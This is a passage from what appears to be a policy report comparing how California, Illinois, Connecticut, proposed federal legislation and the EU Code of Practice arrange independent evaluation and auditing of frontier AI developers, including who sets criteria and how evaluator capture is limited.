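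American states have chosen quite different divisions. The status and contents of the American measures in the table come mainly from Kalkar and colleagues.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Who sets the criteria | Rule on the evaluator's independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted; no duty to hire an evaluator | Evaluator, which must document its methods | Must show independence to a state agency |
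| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | State law, and partly the developer's own published framework | Audit must be independent; developer hires the auditor |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted as a pilot | State sets the risk standards | State can select up to five organisations |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Proposed in Congress | Congress sets the focus on catastrophic risk | Evaluator needs a federal licence |
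| EU Code of Practice | In use, but companies choose whether to sign | Signatory defines acceptable risk; evaluators conduct tests | Evaluators must be qualified and independent |

California's law gives evaluators the most freedom. An organisation can be designated an independent verification organisation if it demonstrates expertise, independence and documented methods, which can be its own. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. But developers do not have to use a designated organisation, and those that do can hire the one whose methods they like best. The result is rather like the market for credit ratings, with some screening of the agencies.

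Illinois's law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Every year they must also hire a third party to audit whether they comply with that part of the law. The developer therefore picks the auditor and writes one of the main documents the auditor will examine. A vague framework may be easier to comply with than a precise one, so the audit's usefulness will depend heavily on how much detail the state requires.

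Connecticut's pilot offers the best protection against capture by developers, because the state both sets the standards and selects the organisations that apply them. Developers can still lobby the state, but they must do so before anyone knows how a particular model scored. However, it is only a pilot, and it provides little evidence of whether a state could keep such standards up to date.

The FRONTIER AI Act would require organisations licensed through the US Commerce Department to assess large frontier developers every six months and verify that they are mitigating catastrophic risks. The six-month cycle would make it much harder for a company to end an evaluator's access after a bad report, at least if it couldn't immediately replace that evaluator with a friendlier one. CNBC reports that Fathom helped draft the bill, and that OpenAI's head of global affairs met one of its sponsors to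 support the provision on verification organisations.

An earlier discussion draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have made the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, responsible for most of the licensing. An Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence for organisations that can show they are independent of the AI industry and have rigorous methods. A Virginia law only allows a state commission to study whether such organisations would be useful.

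Many of these measures state that standards for AI tests don't yet exist, and rely on guidance from governments, standards bodies and academics. A committee that includes developers' employees may therefore set the details of an indicator, even if the law requires an independent evaluator to apply it.

The EU's Code of Practice commits its signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models in certain circumstances, but each signatory still defines in its own safety framework how much risk is acceptable. Public authorities have a stronger option under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself in some cases, or appoint independent experts to do it.

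Legislators have found it easier to regulate evaluators' finances than their criteria, since a law can ban shares, bonuses and fees that depend on the result without defining any harms. Such rules reduce the motive to choose a lenient indicator, but an evaluator with no conflict of interest can still have to use a developer's framework. Conversely, a state might write excellent criteria but let each company choose and pay the auditor who applies them, which is roughly what Gujarat did before the experiment.

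To protect both the evaluator's independence and its choice of criteria, a law would need to make evaluation compulsory, give the evaluator a right of access, and keep the developer from choosing the evaluator or blocking the report. It would also need to let a public body choose the harms and thresholds, and let the evaluator choose the indicators. Supervising this system would be expensive. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI, as it already does for nuclear safety and the life sciences.
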